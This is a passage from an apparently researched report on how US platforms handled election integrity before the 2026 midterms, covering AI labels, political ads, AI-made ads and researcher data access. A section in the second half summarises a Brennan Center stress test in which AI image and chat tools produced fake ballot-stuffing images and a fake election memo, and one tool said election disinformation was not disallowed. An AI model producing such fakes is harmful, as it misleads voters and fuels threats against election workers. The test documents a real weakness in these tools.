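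The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states secure their elections, has lost about a third of its workforce. NPR's *Efforts to fight foreign influence and protect elections in question under Trump* reported that CISA had put its disinformation staff and ten regional election security advisers on leave. Clark and Mannix (2026) report in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that Trump's 2027 budget would cut another $700 million from the agency, which could require 900 more layoffs.

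The FBI task force was the most direct loss for the platforms because it shared what it learned about foreign deception with social media companies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*, published by Defense One on 14 October, that both states and industry were getting less federal help before the midterms. CISA's losses probably mattered more to county election offices, whose computers it helps to protect, than to Meta or TikTok.

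The platforms can still do much of the work themselves, but agencies can obtain evidence and take action that companies can't.

| Stage | What a platform can do alone | What federal agencies could add |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a lead | Spot suspicious activity on its own service | Warnings from intelligence and criminal investigations |
| Linking the accounts | Compare devices, addresses and behaviour | Evidence from servers and messages outside the platform |
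| Attribution | Identify a country, and sometimes an organisation | Proof of who gave the orders or paid |
| Disruption | Remove accounts | Prosecute people or attack the operators' computers |
| Telling the public | Describe what happened on its service | Describe a country's whole campaign |

An FBI affidavit about Russia's 2024 influence effort described "strategy meetings" between a Russian company and Kremlin officials about influencing American voters. No platform could have discovered those meetings from login data. CNN (2026) later revealed that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, had planned to knock out servers that one of the Russian companies used. The Russians kept producing content until election day, but a source briefed on the hacking said it had slowed them down.

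Meta's removals since February 2025 show that a company can find foreign networks without the FBI task force, but not how many more Meta would have found, or how much sooner, with the task force's help.

The administration argued that these programmes were restricting free speech. The argument reflects a reasonable concern, since a company may feel pressure to remove a post when the FBI flags it, and a mistaken tip could silence an American. But the government could have addressed this by limiting its tips to evidence about who controls an account and publishing them after the election. Foreign operatives who pose as voters in Atlanta deceive Americans about who is speaking, and the government can expose them without taking a side on what they wrote.

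The cuts are also hard to reconcile with Trump's own claim of foreign interference. He has repeatedly rejected intelligence findings that Russia tried to help him in 2016, but in July 2026 he used a prime-time address to accuse China of interfering in the 2020 election. Asked in October about foreign influence campaigns, a White House spokeswoman said the administration was prosecuting election crimes, strengthening infrastructure and protecting voters from fraud and coercion. These measures do not replace a team that looks for fake accounts run from abroad.

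Meta, X and YouTube made their documented cuts at least a year before the FBI task force closed, so the federal government's withdrawal did not cause the cuts, but it made them more harmful. If a Russian network smears a member of Congress, a platform now has to find the campaign with less outside help and perhaps a smaller team. The loss of the government's foreign-influence offices makes little difference when an American falsely posts that a polling place has closed, because the response depends mainly on the platform's own staff and software.

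## AI-generated content and political advertising

The claim that platforms cut their election protections is less true of AI content and political ads than of fact-checking or staffing. Meta, YouTube and TikTok have all added AI labels since 2023, and Meta still pauses new political ads before election day. But Meta's labels replaced a rule under which it removed some deceptive videos, and platforms failed to label most AI posts in tests.

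### How a label reaches a post

A platform can learn that a picture is synthetic from the file or from the person who uploads it.

The main standard for marking files is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. If someone makes a picture of a polling place with an AI tool that supports the standard, the tool attaches a record to the file that names the tool and identifies the picture as AI-generated. The record also contains a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the picture, and the tool signs the record electronically. When the user uploads the file, the platform's software checks the signature and recalculates the fingerprint. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the record belongs to that picture and the platform can add a label.

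Some tools also put a watermark, too faint for people to notice, in the pixels or the sound. Google's version is called SynthID. A watermark usually survives cropping and compression better than a C2PA record does, but only software designed for that watermark can read it.

If the file carries no signal, the platform relies largely on the user to disclose AI-generated content. Meta requires people to declare photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they created or altered digitally, and may penalise those who don't. Its "AI info" label shows whether the information came from the file or from the user. Meta's midterm plan doesn't extend the requirement to still images. Labelling a fake photograph of someone stuffing a ballot box would therefore depend on whether Meta's software finds a signal.

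YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic AI scenes since March 2024. It usually puts a notice in the video's description, but for sensitive subjects such as elections it may also show one on the video itself. TikTok requires labels on realistic AI content and began reading C2PA records in May 2024. X also labels some AI content, according to *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Express Tribune.

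An AI label describes how someone made a post, not whether the post is true. The voting machine in the 2024 Kentucky video was real, so an AI label would not have helped the millions of people who saw the video.

### Why labels go missing

C2PA records are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many apps discard the record when they compress an upload. Some image generators, including models that people run on their own computers, don't add one at all. People who want to deceive voters also have little reason to declare that they used AI, so the system works best for users who aren't trying to hide it.

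In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms. The file carried a C2PA record, which should have made it easy to identify as AI-generated. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, and they had to open the description to find out.

One video can't establish how often platforms label AI content, but Indicator ran a larger audit that year. It published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only about 30% of them. Meta and Google failed to label some content made with their own AI tools. Both audits took place about a year before the midterms, so the platforms had time to improve. Most of them had already promised before the 2024 election to label AI content.

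With a rate that low, voters can infer very little from the absence of a label. Suppose that 10 of every 100 posts are AI-generated and the platform labels three of those 10. Seven of the 97 unlabelled posts are AI-generated, so each has about a 7% chance of being synthetic, compared with 10% if there were no labels. Voters who assume that unlabelled posts are genuine could be worse off than they were without labels.

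The Oversight Board criticised Meta's labelling in 2025, in a case about an audio clip that supposedly recorded two politicians planning to rig an election in Iraqi Kurdistan. The clip circulated shortly before the vote. Meta told the Board that it could automatically detect and label still images but not video or audio. Those are the formats that can most convincingly fake a candidate's statements. The Board called for Meta to invest in labelling video and audio at scale, and to label every copy of a manipulated clip once it had labelled one.

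Labels can also mislead. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta was putting "Made with AI" on real photographs they had only retouched. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", then moved the label into a menu for content that AI had edited but not created. This was fair to the photographers, but it also made the label less visible on deceptive edits, such as a real photograph of a ballot box with a fraudster added using AI.

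Even prominent labels on AI-generated ads may do little to protect voters from misinformation. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers don't stop false ads from persuading voters. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, similarly says that voters may recognise an ad as AI and still absorb its misinformation.

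In February 2024, Google, Meta, TikTok, X and other companies signed an accord promising to look for deceptive AI content in that year's elections and to educate the public about it. The accord covered only 2024 and has lapsed. In April 2026, Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The American Prospect (2026) that platforms should renew those commitments. He also urged campaigns to attach origin records to their authentic videos and press releases. These records could help journalists check whether a clip came from a candidate, but ordinary voters would benefit only if platforms preserved and displayed them.

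### Who may buy political ads

The four companies differ more on political ads than on AI labels. Google, X and TikTok set their main rules before the midterm campaign.

| Company | Who may buy political ads | AI disclosure in ads | Pause around election day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertisers who complete an authorisation process and add a "paid for by" line | Required in certain cases, since 2024 | No new ads in the final week; ads already shown may continue |
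| Google, including YouTube | Advertisers who verify their identity; since 2020, they may target people only by age, gender, postcode and the content they are viewing | Required for realistic synthetic people and events, since 2023 | None beforehand; Google paused US election ads after the polls closed in 2020 and 2024 |
| X | US advertisers whom X approves, since it lifted its ban in 2023 | No separate requirement in the 2023 rules | None |
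| TikTok | Nobody; it banned political ads in 2019 and barred politicians' and parties' accounts from all advertising in 2022 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

X made the largest change since 2020. Twitter banned political ads worldwide in 2019, but under Musk the company brought them back. Its 2023 rules forbade ads with false information intended to undermine confidence in an election, so X is stricter about fraud claims in ads than in ordinary posts.

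TikTok's ban on political ads predates the joint venture that now runs its American app. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, lists Meta, Google, Snapchat and X among its digital sources for 2026 but not TikTok, which is consistent with the ban still being in force. The ban applies only to paid promotion, so a campaign can still post an attack video on TikTok, and the recommendation software may show it to millions of people at no cost.

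Meta requires advertisers to disclose AI use when an ad realistically shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did, a person who doesn't exist, or an invented event. They needn't disclose minor edits such as cropping or colour correction. Meta adds the disclosure to the ad and to its Ad Library, a public archive that holds more than 18 million American entries and keeps each for seven years.

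On 1 June 2026, Meta announced that it would add information to ads it detected were made with another company's AI tools. The information appears in a new "About this ad" tool, which also covers political ads. Meta can now rely less on advertisers' honesty, but the system still depends on detection, and voters who don't open the tool will miss the information.

The other main protection is Meta's block on new political, electoral and social issue ads in the final week of the campaign, when, Meta says, there may not be enough time to contest new claims. Campaigns & Elections' *Meta Will Continue Banning New Political Ads Before Election Day* (2026) reported in February that the company had no plans to reconsider the block, despite its looser moderation elsewhere.

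Meta's reasoning is sound, and the block matters more now that fact-checking has ended, since Community Notes contributors can't correct ads. But the block exempts any ad shown at least once before the final week, and in earlier elections Meta let advertisers raise the budgets of those ads during the block. If Meta allows this again, a group could show a new attack ad to a few dozen people on 26 October and spend heavily on it from 31 October. Most voters would first see the accusation in the last days of the campaign, and the block would protect the accuser by preventing the candidate from buying a new Facebook ad to answer it. Meta could fix this by requiring ads to reach a meaningful number of people before the deadline, or by letting candidates run replies.

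### How many political ads used AI

The Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 election cycle. It published its first count for the midterms in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (May 2026), and the total then grew almost sevenfold in less than five months.

| Date of count | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads from the Republican side | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
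|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts spending on AI-generated political ads at $137 million up to 11 October. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports that the 220 ads ran in 34 states and that Democrats paid for 12% of them. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cited a higher figure from the journalism institute Poynter, with Republican-affiliated groups behind 90% of the ads.

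The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes how researchers identify political ads with AI-generated content. They follow news reports about such ads, search for ads with AI disclaimers, and ask trained coders to flag others that look AI-made. The team then confirms the flagged ads, and AdImpact estimates what each one cost to run. The project calls its total an undercount, because coders can spot an obvious deepfake but may miss an AI-generated crowd in the background.

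Better detection probably explains some of the growth, since the coders had just started work in May, but the growth is too large for that to be the only cause. Better detection may also explain part of the fall in the share of ads with disclaimers. A search for disclaimers finds ads that have them, so the early list would have contained too many of these ads, and the coders later added ads that disclosed nothing. The number of ads with a disclaimer rose from about 16 to about 59, even though their share fell. In September, ads without disclaimers made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending, so advertisers spent more on the average ad without a disclaimer than on the average ad with one.

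These figures don't measure deception because, as Rogelberg notes, AI may supply anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness. The sums are also small compared with total campaign spending. In the two weeks to 11 October, advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races, more than three times what the project had found for AI ads over the entire cycle.

The project's counts also don't measure what the platforms allowed. They cover ads on broadcast television, on internet-connected televisions and online, and the published totals don't separate ads on Facebook from those on a local TV station. Some YouTube advertising falls under connected television. The project counts only disclaimers inside the ads, so an ad without one may still have carried a label from Meta or Google. The count is most useful as evidence of demand for AI in political ads. Campaigns hardly used AI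 in ads in 2024, so the AI labels that platforms designed for that year faced their first serious test in 2026.

### The Talarico video

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate, released an AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. It shows him smiling in front of a Texas flag and saying, "Radicalised white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." He then adds, "So true. So true." According to PolitiFact (2026), Talarico wrote the posts read out in the video, but the footage of him reading them is fake. Reuters reported that the words "AI-generated" appeared in easily missed type in the lower right-hand corner.

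The committee's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, said Democrats were "panicking after seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words." The defence has some force, since nobody would have called the posts fabricated if the committee had shown them as screenshots. But the committee invented the delighted expression and tone of voice in the video, along with the suggestion that he repeated the posts to a camera while running for the Senate, and voters judge candidates partly on such things.

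The published rules treat the video differently depending on the platform and on whether anyone paid to promote it.

| Platform | As a paid ad | As an ordinary post |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Allowed with authorisation, a "paid for by" line and AI disclosure | Allowed; the user must declare AI use |
| YouTube | Allowed with verification and AI disclosure | Allowed; the creator must declare AI use |
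| X | Allowed for an approved advertiser | Allowed unless X judges it deceptive and likely to cause harm; a Community Note may appear |
| TikTok | Banned | Allowed with an AI label, unless it breaks TikTok's rules on misleading AI content about public figures |

The warning that Reuters described came from the committee, and Reuters reported no label, note or restriction from any platform. Meta and YouTube normally required at most a label, so even perfect enforcement would probably have left the video online.

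Facebook might have removed the Talarico video in 2020 under Meta's old rule against deceptive AI videos, though it is a borderline case because Talarico had written the words. A video from Mike Collins, then seeking the Republican nomination for the Senate in Georgia, fits the old rule better. In it, an AI-generated Senator Jon Ossoff says of farmers, "I wouldn't know. I've only seen a farm on Instagram." A later ad by Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, showed an AI-generated Talarico delivering an invented monologue on God and gender while writing in a Bible with a crayon. Meta could still have left such videos up as satire or as newsworthy, but critics are right that it had a rule for removing them in 2020 and by 2026 normally asked only for disclosure.

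The end of fact-checking also matters for AI-generated ads, mainly those by outside groups. Meta exempted politicians and parties from fact-checks, so they probably would not have applied to the Republican committee. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group that released its own AI videos of Talarico in June, would not have been exempt. If the group had bought Facebook ads under the old system, a fact-checker could have rated them "Altered" and Meta would have stopped running them. Ending the checks left a large gap, because outside groups paid for 77% of the advertising in the Texas Senate race in the two weeks to 11 October.

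State laws filled little of this gap. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Reuters that 28 states had laws on AI in political ads, and by October Greenwood counted 30 that required a disclaimer. Many of these laws apply only to campaigns, not to other people who share a video. Texas considered a broader disclosure requirement for political ads in 2025, but the bill never became law (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

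Voters disapprove of the practice much more strongly than the rules restrict it. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. That gives platforms some protection from criticism if they go beyond requiring disclosure, at least for paid ads, which they have always been freer to refuse.

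### Image generators that the platforms own

Some companies that run social media platforms also offer generative AI tools, such as Google's Gemini, Meta AI, and X's Grok. By 2026, a user could make fake content with Meta's software and post it on Meta's network.

The Brennan Center tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated some of the tests in October. In the first part, researchers gave six chatbots false claims from election deniers' profiles and posts, on subjects such as rigged machines and noncitizen voting. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, but they made smaller errors. Claude, for example, rejected the idea that one bribed worker could rig an election but wrongly stated that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

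The second part tested images, video and audio, and the results were much worse. According to Ahmed, who worked on the study, every tool produced convincing fakes. The fakes included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) names Gemini and Grok among the chatbots that failed to refuse requests for images based on familiar election conspiracies.

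| Tool | Result in the October tests or the main study |
|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | In October, no longer put a visible watermark on its images, as it had in the spring |
| Meta AI | In October, made an image of a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, with some garbled text |
| Grok (X) | Told the researchers that its list of disallowed activities didn't include election disinformation |
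| ChatGPT (OpenAI, for comparison) | In October, answered election fraud prompts with cartoons instead of the realistic images it had sometimes made before |

The change at Gemini affects voters directly because a visible mark stays on a picture when someone takes a screenshot, and people can read it without software. Google's invisible SynthID watermark can still help platforms that check for it. Meta AI's result is a single image, and chatbots can respond differently to the same request on different days, so the result shows that the safeguard was unreliable but not that Meta deliberately relaxed it. ChatGPT's improvement suggests that the problem could be fixed before the election.

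Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI is part of the cause. A realistic AI-generated image of an election worker stuffing a ballot box could add to those threats even if it changes no votes.

The researchers also showed the fakes to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves. This is a serious problem for voters who use a chatbot to check a suspicious picture. The result is weaker evidence about platform labels, because a platform reads the record or watermark in a file and doesn't have to judge the picture from its appearance.

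The chatbots failed again after California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August. The act requires large AI companies to put origin data in the images their systems generate and to offer free detection tools. A related California law, which does not take effect until January 2027, two months after the midterms, requires large platforms to look for this data, show it to users and stop knowingly removing it.

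## Outside researchers' access to platform data

Access to platform data helps protect elections because it lets outsiders find deceptive campaigns that a platform has missed and check the company's claims about its own work. That access has narrowed since 2020. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and election officials used to monitor Facebook and Instagram, and X now charges for data it once gave away. University researchers can get some data from Meta that CrowdTangle never offered, but Meta's and TikTok's research tools leave out most information about how the companies moderate posts.

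### CrowdTangle and X's free data

Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded CrowdTangle in 2011. Facebook bought it in 2016 and made it free. Users could search public posts on Facebook and Instagram, rank them by likes, comments and shares, follow chosen accounts over time, and export the results with links. Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024) reported that Facebook gave election boards in every state access in 2020 to help them quickly spot misinformation and voter suppression. An official could search for a county's name, see which false claim about its polling places was being shared most, and correct that one first.

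CrowdTangle also helped outsiders find organised campaigns. Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino in Italy, used its data to detect accounts that worked together to share the same links. His project passed new results to fact-checkers and disinformation experts three times a day.

In 2020, with Giglietto's help, the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose set up a Twitter account that listed each day's top link posts by American Facebook pages, ranked by engagement. Partisan outlets and right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino regularly dominated the list, which embarrassed Facebook executives.

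Meta shut down CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, twelve weeks before the presidential election, although more than 170 people and organisations had signed a letter asking it to wait until January. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called CrowdTangle a "degrading tool" because it couldn't measure how many people saw a post. The criticism was fair, since a post that makes people angry can attract many comments without having the most viewers. But the replacement, Meta Content Library, was already running, and Meta could have kept both until January.

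Before 2023, researchers could search X posts and read timelines for free through the company's API, an interface that lets software request data in bulk, according to the pricing guide *X (Twitter) API Pricing in 2026*. X later limited free access to publishing posts and sold reading access through flat-rate plans, which Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026) lists at $200 and $5,000. In February 2026, X began charging for each post read instead. Only "for-good public utility apps" kept free access, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026).

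PostEverywhere, which sells scheduling software, puts X's new price at $0.005 for each post read. At that rate, a study of 10,000 posts would cost $50, less than the cheapest old plan, but collecting three million posts, the most X allows in a month without an enterprise contract, would cost $15,000. Researchers who already know which accounts to examine would therefore pay much less than those who need to search widely for a campaign that nobody has noticed yet.

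### The tools available in 2026

The table draws on the companies' own rules, including Meta's *Get access*, TikTok's *Research Tools* and YouTube's *Program policies*.

| Company | Who can get access in the United States | What they can see | Wait and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Researchers at universities, and at non-profits that do research as a core activity | Posts by Pages, groups and many public accounts, with view counts; most personal accounts need at least 100 followers | Usually four to six weeks; free in Meta's own research environment |
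| X | Anyone who pays | Public posts, up to three million a month | No research application; about $0.005 a post |
| TikTok | Academics; other non-profits only in a limited trial | Public accounts and content | Usually up to four weeks |
| YouTube | Students, research staff and faculty at institutions that grant degrees, if they intend to publish | Descriptive data on all public videos | YouTube must first approve an application |

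These rules exclude many former CrowdTangle users. State election boards don't qualify for Meta Content Library because they are neither universities nor research non-profits. For-profit newsrooms don't qualify either.

The waiting times also make it hard to respond to a new rumour. A team that wanted access to Meta's data by 3 November needed to apply by about 22 September. TikTok's four-week wait can become much longer. KInIT's *When Research APIs Close the Door* reports that the Slovak research institute first got working access in September 2025, after 21 months. TikTok had initially rejected it because it wasn't a university.

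Even approved researchers may see a post too late. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that new posts can take up to four days to reach Meta's and TikTok's research tools. A false claim posted on the morning of election day, a Tuesday, might not appear there until Saturday. The tools never include Stories, which disappear after 24 hours.

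Meta Content Library improves on CrowdTangle in some ways. It includes view counts, comments and short videos, and Meta doesn't ask to review papers before researchers publish them. In March 2026, Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) said the company had continued to expand access, partly to support research on election integrity. But Meta lets researchers download posts only from prominent accounts, such as Facebook Pages with at least 15,000 followers. Researchers must analyse all other posts inside a secure system, which rules out automatic alerts like those Giglietto's project sent to fact-checkers.

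Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured what Instagram's and TikTok's research tools leave out. They ran one test account on Instagram before the 2024 US presidential election and another on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They recorded more than 4,000 posts that the apps recommended, then looked for them in the research tools.

Meta's follower threshold excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. Political posts became unavailable about twice as often. Some of the missing posts had reached millions of views. Two accounts can't represent what everyone sees. Both companies have since changed which posts researchers can access, so the gaps may have been smaller in 2026.

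Missing information about the posts that remain is a more serious obstacle to checking election protections. TikTok sends 186 pieces of information about a video to a user's browser but gives researchers only 32 of them. For an Instagram post, researchers get 100 of 236. The missing items include AI labels, moderation labels and signs that the platform had limited a post's reach. A researcher might use TikTok's tool to find a false video about voting machines but be unable to tell whether TikTok had stopped recommending it.

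Companies defend such limits as protection for users' privacy. Privacy is a good reason to restrict what researchers can publish about someone with 50 followers, but a weaker reason to withhold a label that the platform has already sent to every viewer. Bekavac and Palmieri also point out that X cited confidentiality to keep researchers out while selling data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

### Archives of political ads

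Outsiders can study political ads more easily than ordinary posts. Social Media Lab's *PoliDashboard Launches Major Update to Advance Transparency in Political Advertising* (2025) describes a free website that uses data from Meta's Ad Library to show who is buying political ads, how much they spend and whom they target. Google opened an Ads Transparency Center in March 2023, according to Pitt Cyber. Twitter closed its equivalent in January 2021, before Musk bought the company.

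In May 2025, Meta began removing political ads from its Ad Library for the first time (Axios, *Meta to start removing expired ads from political ad archive*, 2025). When the library launched in 2018, Meta promised to keep each ad for seven years, as it noted in an update to *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content* (Leathern, 2018). The removals therefore didn't break that promise, and they didn't affect anyone's ability to monitor ads in the 2026 campaign.

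Meta's seven-year limit on keeping ads in its archive makes it harder to compare elections. By November 2026, every ad from the 2018 midterms, the first American election in the archive, had passed that limit. Ads from the 2020 campaign will reach it by the end of 2027. Anyone who wants to test whether Meta enforced its ad rules more strictly in 2020 than in 2026 will need to copy the 2020 ads before then. Who Targets Me's *The disappearing ad library* argues that keeping older ads would require only an extremely minor technical change.

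### Fewer groups watching elections

American research groups have also lost staff and money. The Stanford Internet Observatory helped lead the coalition that wrote *The Long Fuse* about the 2020 election. In 2024, after investigations by House Republicans and lawsuits over the observatory's work, Stanford let the contracts of several staff lapse, including DiResta's, but denied that it was dismantling the observatory. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, began cancelling grants for misinformation research.

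Other projects depended on CrowdTangle. Before the tool closed, Columbia Journalism Review warned that Hamilton 68, which tracked Russian propaganda, might have to shut down. The closure also threatened Illuminating, a project that analysed presidential candidates' social media accounts.

Outside groups, including ISD, the Brennan Center and the Wesleyan Media Project, still published plenty of research on the midterms. Most of it examined written policies, AI tools or ads. The 2020 coalition had also watched for new rumours during voting and alerted the platforms to them, which takes more staff and faster access to data.

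### The European right to data

Sharing data with researchers is voluntary in the United States, but the European Union's Digital Services Act requires it of services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the law (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Under the act, researchers can request data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, and, with a national regulator's approval, internal data. The Commission adopted the detailed rules for internal access in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. Researchers could use internal records to learn things that public posts don't show, such as how many people saw a false claim before a platform demoted it.

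Americans can't use this law to investigate the midterms, because the research must concern risks within the EU. Bekavac and Mayer note that platforms have rejected applications for not being exclusively about those risks.

Enforcement has also been slow. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access. One violation was X's ban on collecting public data independently, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (July 2026) sets out X's promises to give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and stop forbidding them by contract to collect public data. X has until January 2027 to do so. A board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient, and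 the US government has joined X's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

European regulation has not improved access to every kind of data. Indicator reported that, during a dispute over a separate EU law on political advertising, Google removed its historical data on EU political ads and Meta cut details about targeting and daily spending.

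The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess how their services could harm elections and to reduce those risks. In *From First to Second Iteration* (February 2026), two civil society groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, reviewed the assessments that companies had published in November 2025. They scored each company from 1 ("very weak") to 5 ("very strong") on four criteria.

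| Company | Examines risks from its own design | Covers a broad range of civic risks | Lets outsiders judge whether its measures work | Explains who does the work and whom it consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| TikTok | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The companies mostly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign networks, and paid little attention to how their own ranking software might spread harmful claims. They listed many protections but gave no baseline figures or measurable results, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether a protection works. The reviewers also objected that the companies treated democratic debate mainly as a matter of disinformation around elections, though people can reasonably disagree about how broad an assessment should be.

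The scores measure how well a company explains its risks, not how well it protects voters. X and Google have the same total, although X has cut more of its election protections than most competitors have.

The next assessments, which companies began publishing in late 2026, contain some larger numbers but have the same weakness. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that TikTok had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. It was unclear how many AI-generated videos went unlabelled.

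### What outsiders can and can't check

Public evidence can establish that a company repealed a rule or ended a programme. It can also show who bought political ads on Meta and which posts on X received notes. Tests like Indicator's audit of AI labels can expose weak enforcement, but they can't show what share of election falsehoods a platform catches.

Only the companies can say how many people they assigned to the midterms, how often they demoted false claims about voting, and how many Americans had already seen those claims. Meta alone can count how many fewer warnings American voters saw once its fact-checking programme ended.

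## Why the platforms changed course and how they answered critics

Democratic lawmakers spent much of 2026 asking the companies for figures that outsiders couldn't find, such as how many people worked on the midterms. The platforms' best defence is that they used to take down too much lawful speech. This justifies some of the changes, but it doesn't explain why Meta and X cut their election staff in 2022 and 2023. They more likely did that to save money. Political pressure probably contributed to Meta's decision to end American fact-checking, which it announced 13 days before Donald Trump returned to office.

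### What the lawmakers wanted

Senators Alex Padilla and Mark Warner and Representatives Jim Himes and Joe Morelle, all senior Democrats, signed the October letters that warned of "backsliding." Warner and Himes were the leading Democrats on the Senate and House intelligence committees, and Padilla and Morelle were the leading Democrats on the committees that oversee elections. The four wrote to the heads of social media companies and AI developers. DiMolfetta reported that they wanted stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. In a news release that Targeted News Service carried on 21 October, they urged the companies to "enhance—not reduce" their election security work.

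The companies had only two weeks left. Meta could still have moved staff onto election work or prioritised notes about voting procedures, but nobody could have rebuilt a fact-checking programme in that time.

Earlier letters had given the platforms more time. In March, Sen. Mark Warner's office called on social media firms, AI companies and makers of editing software to be more open, work together and enforce their rules (*Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026). In June, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), a letter from civil society groups, raised a danger specific to this election. States had redrawn many districts and election law had changed, so voters were already confused about where and how to vote, and more likely to believe false posts about polling places.

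Representative Kevin Mullin and 18 other House Democrats made the most detailed demands in an August letter to Mark Zuckerberg, *Meta Election Integrity Letter 8.17.26* (2026), published by Mullin's office. They recalled that Meta had once shown legislators its election war rooms, and called that earlier work "both substantial and effective". They objected to the end of fact-checking and to weaker automated enforcement. They also cited internal documents, reported by NPR in 2025, suggesting that AI could take over up to 90% of Meta's reviews of privacy and integrity risks. Staff used to do these reviews before Meta launched a feature or changed its ranking software. If AI approves a change that favours unverified rumours, there may be nobody to object before the change affects what voters see.

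The letter contained nine questions, with answers due by 18 September. The answers on election staffing and budgets for 2020, 2024 and 2026 would show whether Meta had rebuilt its election unit. Those on response times to election officials would show how long a false poll closing time stayed up after a county reported it. The figure for total removals since 2023 would be less useful, because removals could fall for several reasons.

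Another question was whether paid influencers must disclose who pays them. Daniel Kreiss, a professor of political communication at the University of North Carolina, told the broadcaster KQED that "a massive political influencer economy" is hidden from the public (Jackson, 2026, *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta's Content Moderation 'Inadequate' Ahead of 2026 Midterms*). Ad libraries don't reveal these payments when a campaign pays an influencer directly instead of buying an ad from the platform.

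Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, so they couldn't force anyone to answer. They take control of Congress on 3 January 2027 and gain subpoena power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers say they will pursue, whose subjects include platforms and elections. Meta may therefore still have to disclose its 2026 staffing.

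### How the companies answered

Meta did not respond to KQED's request for comment on the August letter. It did reply to Indicator's findings about Community Notes in September, arguing that notes now appear on more posts than fact-checks once did.

The companies published their main statements about the midterms before the October letters, so these address the general criticism but not the letters' demands. Google published its statement in September and TikTok on 5 October, while X's policy dates from November 2025.

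Meta made the fullest case that protections remain in its February plan. It said it still enforces its rules against voter interference, electoral violence and false voting instructions. It also said that Facebook sends people who search for election terms to state government websites, and that Instagram offers stickers that link to official voting information. If a user often reads posts in a second language, Facebook shows voting reminders in that language too.

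State and local officials have sent more than one billion notifications through Facebook's Voting Alerts. These alerts offer protection because they can reach people before a rumour does. But the total covers several elections and counts all notifications sent, whether or not they were read. An alert with the correct polling hours also doesn't let people know that a post they saw earlier was false.

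### The argument for taking down less

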